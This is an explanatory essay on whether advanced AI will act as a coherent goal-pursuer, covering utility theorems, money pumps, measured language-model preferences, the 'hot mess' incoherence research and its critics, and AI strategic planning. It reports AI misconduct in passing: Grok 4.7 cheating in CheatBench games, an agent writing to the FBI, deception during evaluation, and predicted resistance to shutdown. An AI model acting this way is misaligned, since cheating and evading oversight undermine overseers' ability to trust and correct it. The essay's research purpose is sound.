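Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It starts with A and $100. A trader offers it C in return for A and $1, and it accepts because it prefers C. The trader then offers B for C and another dollar, and then A for B and a third dollar. The agent accepts both and ends up with A again, but only $97. After 33 rounds it has A and $1. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that ranked A above B and B above C would have refused the first trade.

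No utility function over A, B and C can describe the agent that loses its money, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

### What the utility theorem proves

The mathematics behind the argument is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem uses four axioms:

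- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and will keep Y when the chance of Z is high enough.
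- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some Z instead.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when someone can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find a lottery's expected utility, you multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results.

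For example, suppose an agent likes X best and Z least, so we assign them utilities of 1 and 0. If the agent is indifferent between having Y for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of X and a 30 per cent chance of Z, then Y has a utility of 0.7. A fair coin toss between Y and Z therefore has an expected utility of 0.35. A 40 per cent chance of X, with Z otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.40, so the agent must prefer it to the coin toss.

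The theorem does not prove that any real agent satisfies the axioms, or that an agent that satisfies them calculates anything. It also does not limit what the agent wants, so a player who always tries to lose at chess can satisfy the axioms as well as one who always tries to win.

### From avoiding losses to pursuing results

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales sets out an argument inspired by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. On this argument, anyone who breaks one of the axioms can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and accepting such trades would be incompetent, so advanced AI will avoid them. It will therefore satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, act as if it maximises expected utility.

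Many writers add that such an agent will pursue results in the world and will therefore seek resources and resist being shut down. If every step of the argument were sound, ability alone would be a reason to think that an agent's behaviour serves some goal, but a forecaster would still have to find out which goal.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah rejects the last step. He points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, provided that the function can depend on the whole history of what happens. For example, a function could give an agent 1 point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 points otherwise. A robot that only twitches would get a perfect score, yet it has no goal in the ordinary sense, and there is no obvious way to exploit it.

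Even the victim of the money pump maximises a function of this kind. As Bales explains, we can suppose its tastes depend on the time, so that it valued C most at the first trade, B most at the second and A most at the third. On that description, it got what it wanted every time. But we can't predict from this description whether it will accept a fourth trade, because we can extend the function to fit either answer.

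The theorem doesn't restrict what an agent's utility can depend on. To predict an outcome, a forecaster has to add a restriction, and it has to be true of the agent. Suppose the friend driving to the airport turns left, right and left, and arrives on time. His drive maximises a utility function that gives him a point for each of those turns. It also maximises one that gives him a point for reaching the airport before the flight leaves, whatever the route. If roadworks then close the right turn, the first function gives every remaining option at that junction the same score, so a forecaster can't use it to predict where the car will end up. The second function predicts that he will find another route to the airport.

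Shah leaves open the possibility that advanced AI will have goals. He agrees that nobody would build an intelligent version of the twitching robot, and he expects an AI that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. These are claims about what people will build and how, and they need separate evidence.

### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks a weaker argument survives Shah's objection. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She argues that the pressure to be coherent acts on the preferences an agent actually has, and that this pressure remains even if an observer can invent other preferences that fit the agent's behaviour.

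Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home, which looks like a money pump. If they wanted a holiday in Paris, they got what they paid for. If they only cared about which city they ended up in, they wasted the price of two tickets, and correcting the mistake would change what they did next time. Similarly, an AI that resolves a conflict between its preferences about results will behave more like an agent with one goal.

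This is a claim about the direction of change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's point that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness, and treats the arguments as evidence of some pressure of unknown strength. The pressure also acts only where an agent's preferences about results conflict, and the twitching robot has no such preferences.

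Training can supply both the preferences and the pressure to act coherently. In a game like CoinRun, an agent that runs in circles gets no reward, so training makes running in circles less likely. Some models choose actions by predicting which ones go with a given goal. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) proves that retraining such a model on its own actions with reinforcement learning reduces one kind of incoherence and increases the reward it earns. But the agent may come to pursue the wrong goal more consistently, as in CoinRun.

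### An agent with gaps in its preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losses. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof of this claim. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examines the usual candidates and finds that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about losses. "Dutch book" results do involve losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem already assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps connect preferences with losses, but only with extra assumptions about how the agent chooses.

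Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose a woman can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still can't choose, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

Someone might try to exploit the gap in her preferences. She starts with the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, since she prefers neither to the other, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer.

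Thornley proposes a rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The woman gave up the egg and the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The rule doesn't require her to act against her preferences, because she didn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the rule works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can think ahead.

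The rule helps the agent with circular preferences less. That agent could also stop the pump by refusing to buy A back, since A with $97 is worse than the A with $100 it gave up, but it would have to turn down a trade it wants. The woman with the egg follows the rule without turning down any trade she wants, so incomplete preferences are harder to exploit than circular ones.

Thornley adds that the best-known money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness. If an advanced agent can safely have incomplete preferences, those arguments may not apply to it either.

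Among the post's many replies, one commenter found the title misleading, since theorems about coherent agents plainly exist, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that wasn't obviously badly designed. Another suggested candidates, including a system for which comparing everything would take too many resources and one that does nothing in situations unlike its training.

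A more serious reply is that the preferences of an agent following the rule may come to look complete. Once it has chosen the album, it sticks to that choice, and after enough choices an observer might see only a settled ranking. Thornley answers that the woman's refusal to swap back doesn't show what she would choose if offered the egg and the album afresh. A third commenter notes that the rule requires memory, and that some offers can't be refused, as when a wolf attacks a sheep.

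Thornley's argument refutes the claim that avoiding sure losses requires complete preferences, but it affects outcome prediction less than one might expect. A forecaster who knows about the gap in the woman's preferences can still predict that she won't end up with the egg and no dollar, but not whether she will end up with the album or with the egg and the dollar, because her preferences don't determine which.

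### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth it

Bales thinks the whole argument fails, though he suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to predict behaviour. His objection to the first step concerns continuity, for which nobody has found a true money pump. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent chance. That may be strange, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent reduces its risk each time.

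He also doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation completely. A money pump does harm only if someone knows about the agent's conflicting preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Swindlers rarely work this way, since it is easier to lie, make threats or know more than the victim about the stock market. Coherent preferences don't protect against any of these. They may also be impractical, because comparing every possible outcome consistently takes an enormous amount of computation, and developers could put the same effort into improving the system in other ways.

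Company boards are one of his examples. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Each member's ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y (Alice and Carol), Y to Z (Alice and Bob), and Z to X (Bob and Carol). Companies face strong competition and many still decide by majority vote, so these cycles evidently don't do them much harm.

Bales thinks we can still predict that competition and training will push advanced AI towards coherence, mostly in situations it meets often or where somebody is likely to exploit it. This prediction is useful only with independent evidence about what the AI's utility function contains. He suggests studying current systems, or arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals.

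This seems right, and it fits KataGo's blind spot for rings, which its usual opponents never exploited. Pressure to avoid losses removes the weaknesses that opponents exploit, so a forecaster should expect an agent to be coherent where incoherence has led to losses, and less reliably coherent elsewhere.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can also ask existing models what they prefer and check whether the answers are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

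They then fitted a model in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 point higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better such numbers predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

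The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, whereas coin tosses would produce cycles in 25 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes. Some of the values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

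These results are good evidence that larger models answer this kind of question more consistently. The evidence that they act on those answers is weaker. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings, but a forecaster relying on the utilities would still have been wrong more than a third of the time.

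### Whether the question changes the answer

Averaging over the order of the options can hide inconsistency. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will pick each one 50 per cent of the time across both orders, just as an indifferent model would. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) applies a stricter test to reasoning models, counting an answer that changes with the order as a violation of completeness.

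*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the same mix of consistency and inconsistency in choices between financial portfolios. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. But models that scored well on completeness sometimes treated identical portfolios differently. They also failed a test of whether the choice between two options stays the same when other options are available.

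A model's stated preferences can also depend on the format of the question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models offers that paired an item with a price and asked for numerical judgements in several formats. If a model had one stable utility in dollars, the price would determine how its average answers in different formats related to each other. The models' answers did not fit that relationship. A forecaster who measured a model's preferences with one format could therefore be wrong about its answers in another.

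*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for inconsistency that random noise can't explain. Seven open models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life.

The test is stricter than counting cycles. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 80 per cent of the time. If it has a single ranking with random noise, it should choose X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. A rate of 60 per cent would break this rule without creating a cycle. For nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke the rule by more than noise would allow, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B also produced a cycle. It would sacrifice a male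 athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use a different one on different occasions, much as Bales's board contains three consistent members. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but its choices about jokes required about three. OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations required nearly five. Those questions have correct answers, so some of these rankings probably reflect poor knowledge rather than conflicting values. The models were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models they tested.

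### Whether models work for what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a coherent ranking affects how well a model works. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, an even closer fit than in the original paper.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. They were told that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. Each model did the same task once for an outcome it had ranked highly and once for one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the two entries without knowing which was which. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time,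 which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have done better work, since their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. They didn't ignore the prize altogether either, because entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached. Perhaps the models didn't believe that anyone would pay for the outcomes they preferred, but then it is odd that the harmful causes made a difference.

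Preferences may still guide other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. For these models, a measured utility function predicts what they will recommend better than it predicts how hard they will work for it.

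## Do AI failures serve a wrong goal or no goal?

An AI agent can fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. It can also fail by doing things that serve no goal, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it closed its simulated business and wrote to the FBI. A forecaster who works out an agent's wrong goal can use it to predict the next failure, but this method doesn't work for failures that serve no goal.

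Language models may be prone to aimless failures because the first stage of their training teaches them to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, and doesn't give them a goal to pursue. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Janus argued in the September 2022 essay *Simulators* that such a model fits none of the designs that early AI safety researchers had debated. On this view the model is a simulator, which can continue a text as many different characters without sharing any of their aims. If the text introduces a smuggler, the model can plan his route and bribes. It will just as readily write his arrest, and he and his plans disappear when the scene changes.

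A model's ability therefore sets only an upper limit on how well the characters it simulates perform. Given the first half of a chess game between two beginners, a model that predicts text well should continue with beginners' moves, even if it could find better ones. Nobody could predict the quality of those moves from the model's knowledge of chess alone.

Developers then train the model to behave as a helpful assistant and to complete tasks, often with reinforcement learning. Astral Codex Ten describes ChatGPT as no more advanced than its predecessors, only better at hiding how alien their shared design is. Later models have had much more training on tasks, and the rewrite of Bun shows that they can work towards a result for days. But that training seems only partly successful. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and its claim that it would wear a blazer to deliver products looks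 more like a lapse into another character than a plan for making money.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a more general reason to expect aimless failures. His essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, where coherent behaviour is roughly behaviour that one consistent set of goals explains. Many forecasts of disaster assume that a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", pursuing a single goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because people seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. The language models of the time also showed little sign of hidden goals. Their unexpected behaviour was usually badly thought out and depended on chance or on small details of the prompt.

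To test the hypothesis, he recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them what he expected to find.

In the survey, which Sohl-Dickstein called a pilot, the living creatures, organisations and AI models that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. The people ranking intelligence largely agreed with each other, but those ranking coherence often disagreed, so it is unclear what they were judging. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that an intelligent animal may look incoherent only because people don't understand what it is doing, and that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone.

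A commenter noticed another problem with the list of organisations. An organisation has to be well known to get on the list, and both intelligence and coherence probably help it become well known. One that made the list without much intelligence is therefore likely to be unusually coherent. Intelligence and coherence would then look negatively correlated in the survey even if they were unrelated among organisations in general.

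Even if the hypothesis is true, more intelligent agents could still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By that formula, an agent with 100 units of ability that applies 30 per cent of them coherently puts 30 units toward its goal, while an agent with 10 units that applies 80 per cent coherently puts in 8.

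One commenter pointed out that people are much less coherent than amoebas by the survey's standard, yet we kill amoebas whenever we pour bleach down a drain, usually without noticing. Incoherence would protect the weaker side only if it grew fast enough to outweigh the stronger side's extra ability, and the survey didn't measure that.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same question many times and divided their error into two parts:

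error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The value is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 when its answers vary but average out to exactly the right one.

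Suppose a coding agent is scored on a single test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and passes in nine runs out of ten. Its average score is 0.9, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The total error is 0.10, so error-incoherence, the share due to variance, is 90 per cent. If the agent passes only one run in ten, its squared bias is 0.81 and its variance is still 0.09, so error-incoherence is 10 per cent. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the success rate, which is also the chance that a new attempt would pass after a failed run.

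Error-incoherence describes what an agent's errors are like and leaves out how large they are. Here are two imaginary models:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 90% |

Model B has much higher error-incoherence than Model A, but its total error is ten times smaller, and both its bias and its variance are lower. Variance makes up a large share of its error only because it has almost no bias.

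### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers advanced science, and MMLU, which covers many subjects. They also attempted 500 programming tasks from SWE-Bench and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they took three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples, so the variance includes the effect of the prompt as well as chance.

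Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, for every model and task. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection in almost every sample.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the half with more reasoning had much higher error-incoherence. The number of actions had a similar effect on SWE-Bench. Setting a higher reasoning budget, which tells a model to think for longer, instead made the models more accurate and slightly lowered error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4.

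Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long a Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the questions that needed little reasoning, but higher error-incoherence on those that needed the most. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly in that last group.

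With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as statistics predicts. Averaging nine answers from Model B would reduce its variance from 0.018 to 0.002 and its total error from 0.020 to 0.004. Doing the same for Model A would reduce its total error only from 0.200 to about 0.156, because most of its error is bias. Averaging is much harder for an agent that acts in the world, since it usually can't undo one attempt before making another.

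### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also ran a small test of whether networks learn the right goal before they learn to reach it reliably. They wrote an ordinary program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by repeatedly taking a small step in the steepest downhill direction. They recorded 20,000 runs of the program from different starting points, each 4,096 steps long, and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step. Each network then had to descend on its own, starting each step from where its previous step ended.

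Larger networks predicted single steps better and followed the program's path for longer. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The larger ones ended up near the right place on average, but individual runs still ended scattered around it. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps consistently.

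These results led them to suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The researchers acknowledge that they could measure bias only on tasks with a known right answer, such as multiple-choice questions or software tests, so their method can't measure a hidden or open-ended goal. They also didn't investigate why variance grows with longer reasoning, though they note that small errors usually build up over a sequence unless something corrects them.

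The most important limit on their findings concerns badly specified rewards. They further divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe their tasks had almost none of the second. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model could lose its variance and follow its training objective more closely, but the gap between that objective and the developers' intention would remain. Nearly all the remaining failures would then be consistent ones, as in the *CheatBench* board games, where Grok 4.7 tried to cheat in every game although the positions were winnable.

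### Objections to the measure

Critics soon attacked both the definition and the conclusions. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 100 per cent, but that is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, would count as highly coherent. In the comments, David Johnston defended much of the research and replied that rocks are irrelevant because the question is how very capable systems fail.

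On the tasks people measured, the model in RobertM's example would almost always do what its developers intended. That is reassuring about those tasks, but we can't infer from it what the model would do in a situation nobody had tested. RobertM adds that a deceptive AI could look friendly and incoherent for as long as people were measuring it.

RobertM also objects to how the paper presented its results on model size. The abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For the Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Johnston thought the charts showed no clear relationship between size and incoherence, and pointed out that Sonnet 4 was more coherent than the two OpenAI models on some tasks and less coherent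 on others.

The clearest exception is the imitation of the optimiser, which Johnston considers the key result because bias fell faster than variance. RobertM replies that the small networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they couldn't find it, not because they were aiming somewhere else. This seems right, and it applies well beyond that experiment. For example, GPT-5 always failed about a third of METR's tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours and had mixed results on another third. If the mixed tasks went well about half the time, variance would make up only about a sixth of the total error. The rest would count as bias, but the most likely explanation is that some tasks were too hard for GPT-5. A large bias is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal unless we know that the agent could have done the task.

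Another dispute concerns the theoretical argument by Hägele and colleagues that systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a language model producing text. Roughly, the claim means that a system picked at random would have no chance of being an optimiser. RobertM replies, in a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, that the systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero. Language models write it anyway because developers train them to. The objection succeeds, since developers are also working hard to train models that complete long tasks, and the odds of picking a system at random are poor evidence of what they will produce.

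Johnston offers a better argument for the paper's relevance. Many people who fear an AI takeover expect goal misgeneralization in very capable models. A model with that fault should fail in the same direction each time, as the CoinRun agent did. A model could instead pick a new goal at random on each attempt, but it would then probably lose track of its goal during long tasks too. If very capable models mostly fail in inconsistent ways, we should worry somewhat less that they will competently pursue a wrong goal. Johnston didn't know how strong this evidence was, and thought a fair summary of the paper would call it "extremely weak".

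Randomness can also be a sign of good play. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, giving each option a one-third chance, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. Another commenter under RobertM's post worries that such a player would have high error-incoherence however well it played. The problem hardly affects the paper's experiments, where questions had one right answer and guessing was never the best approach. It would matter a great deal if someone applied the measure to negotiation or conflict.

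### Whether long reasoning causes scattered answers

The link between reasoning length and error-incoherence is the paper's best-supported finding, and RobertM accepts that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with task length. The finding could easily have been the opposite, because a mistake that a model makes in all 30 samples adds only to bias. One commenter considered the finding trivial, arguing that harder tasks lead to more mistakes, so the share of error that comes from mistakes should rise unless the model's aims also get worse. This argument assumes that mistakes always vary from sample to sample.

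A separate objection, from a critic on the forum LessWrong, is harder to answer. The critic accepts that comparing attempts at the same question removes most of the effect of difficulty, but says that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the four answers, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. The answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the question itself, even if longer thinking did not make the model less consistent.

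The experiments can't rule this out, so they don't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. The small improvement from higher reasoning budgets is also some evidence against a simple causal link. But a forecaster can use the correlation without knowing its cause. If an agent has reasoned for much longer than usual about a question, it is less likely to give the same answer on another attempt.

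### Two meanings of coherence

Hägele's team accepted some of the criticism. One member replied to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would more precisely name what they had measured. The team member distinguished this from how many errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single attempt resemble each other, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

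The revised blog post uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. One heading originally said that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence", but it now says only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses "incoherence".

Some of the disagreement came from using "coherent" for different abilities. A commenter under RobertM's post suggests calling an agent relatively coherent if small rearrangements of its parts wouldn't make them work together much better, and absolutely coherent if it can organise a great many things towards a task. The commenter's example is Google, which was probably more coherent in the relative sense when it had fewer than ten employees, but can now organise projects that those few people could never have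 attempted.

Similarly, a student who memorises theorems from a textbook can solve more problems, but the new knowledge has few connections to the rest of what they know. The people in Sohl-Dickstein's survey were probably judging something close to relative coherence, which may well fall as agents become more capable.

Predicting outcomes depends much more on absolute coherence. METR's time horizons, which measure something close to it, have been growing quickly. Another commenter adds that an agent may reasonably choose to stay somewhat disorganised, because the effort of becoming more organised could achieve more elsewhere. A more intelligent agent could then permanently defeat a better organised but less intelligent one.

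### Consistency in newer models

More recent tests suggest that scattered failures have continued as models have improved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, models had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them. In another, they had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

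The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family of questions, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4 per cent. But all five got at least one answer right in every family, so their failures rarely came from a complete inability to do that kind of task.

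These figures don't translate directly into error-incoherence, because a model can fail a family either through variance, when its answer to one question changes from try to try, or through bias, when it gets one variant wrong every time. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text, so some of the errors may be stable mistakes in reading a picture. They also kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the models would probably do better on easy questions in general.

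*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models, released over about two years, as agents carrying out tasks. Accuracy rose clearly, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability measure combines several qualities, including whether an agent copes with faulty tools and whether its stated confidence matches its results.

One part of it, outcome consistency, gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If an agent improves from one success in ten attempts to five, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues have good reason to treat consistency as separate from ability, but some of the slow progress may come from agents that used to fail a task every time and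 now sometimes succeed.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether a model's probabilities contradict each other, which is a different kind of inconsistency. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and estimates a 70 per cent chance that the source is careful. It also gives a particular claim a 90 per cent chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50 per cent chance if it is careless. The chance that the claim is true must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78 per cent, so the model contradicts itself if it gives 65 per cent when asked directly.

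The two most consistent of the seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their own calculations by less than 2 percentage points on average. Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but Gemini's tended to persist across wordings while GLM's mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency. The samples were small and the estimates for these two models overlap, so this difference is uncertain.

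In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent models used between 4,400 and 7,200. But when a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more or less consistent. This result doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, who measured the share of error that comes from variance, but it suggests that their finding about reasoning length doesn't extend to every kind of incoherence.

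Potash also found that larger contradictions went with larger errors in all seven models, so a forecaster can identify some unreliable answers without knowing the correct ones.

### Forecasting success when failures are scattered

A forecaster can't work out how often an agent will succeed from error-incoherence alone, because it leaves out the total error. It becomes useful once the success rate is known. Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of their tasks. One fails at random in a tenth of its runs, whatever the task, and the other always fails on the same tenth of tasks. With three independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise success, the first agent would complete 99.9 per cent of tasks, and the second would still complete 90 per cent. For a single attempt, the second agent is easier to predict, because someone who has seen it try a task once knows whether it will succeed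 at that task again, whereas the forecast for the first agent stays at 90 per cent.

Consistent failures matter more when there is an opponent, because an opponent can prepare for a mistake it expects. KataGo won only 2.7 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits against the ring attack, so if each game counts as a pass-or-fail test, its error-incoherence in those games was also 2.7 per cent. If KataGo had made an equally bad mistake at random once in a hundred games, no opponent could have planned for it.

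Scattered failures are also less likely than consistent ones to build towards a single unwanted result, which is the main reason to find the hot mess hypothesis reassuring. But they can still cause serious accidents, and they are not evidence about what the agent does when it succeeds. An agent that acts incoherently in one run out of 50 still pursues its goal in the other 49. If a badly specified reward gave it a harmful goal, those 49 runs would do most of the damage.

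## Would an AI chief executive outplan a human one?

An agent could complete nearly every task it attempts and still have little advantage in planning years ahead, because some events may be impossible for anyone to predict. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make this case in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) by imagining two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI for every job, including chief executive.

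A human chief executive's AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision and recommend it, but it has to explain the benefit in terms of something people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive picks a whole strategy, which may have no short explanation. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found a good answer to every sequence of replies. Anyone who can't follow every branch has to trust the program until the strategy works. Barak and Edelman doubt that a company's board would trust an AI in this way, since people often disagree even about how well a human chief executive has done.

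They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. They expect AI to be far better than people at short-term work but not much better at long-term strategy. If so, an AI with harmful long-term goals would face people who could use other AI systems for all the short-term work. A match between a grandmaster and a chess program is a poor model for that contest, because the grandmaster can't use a program too.

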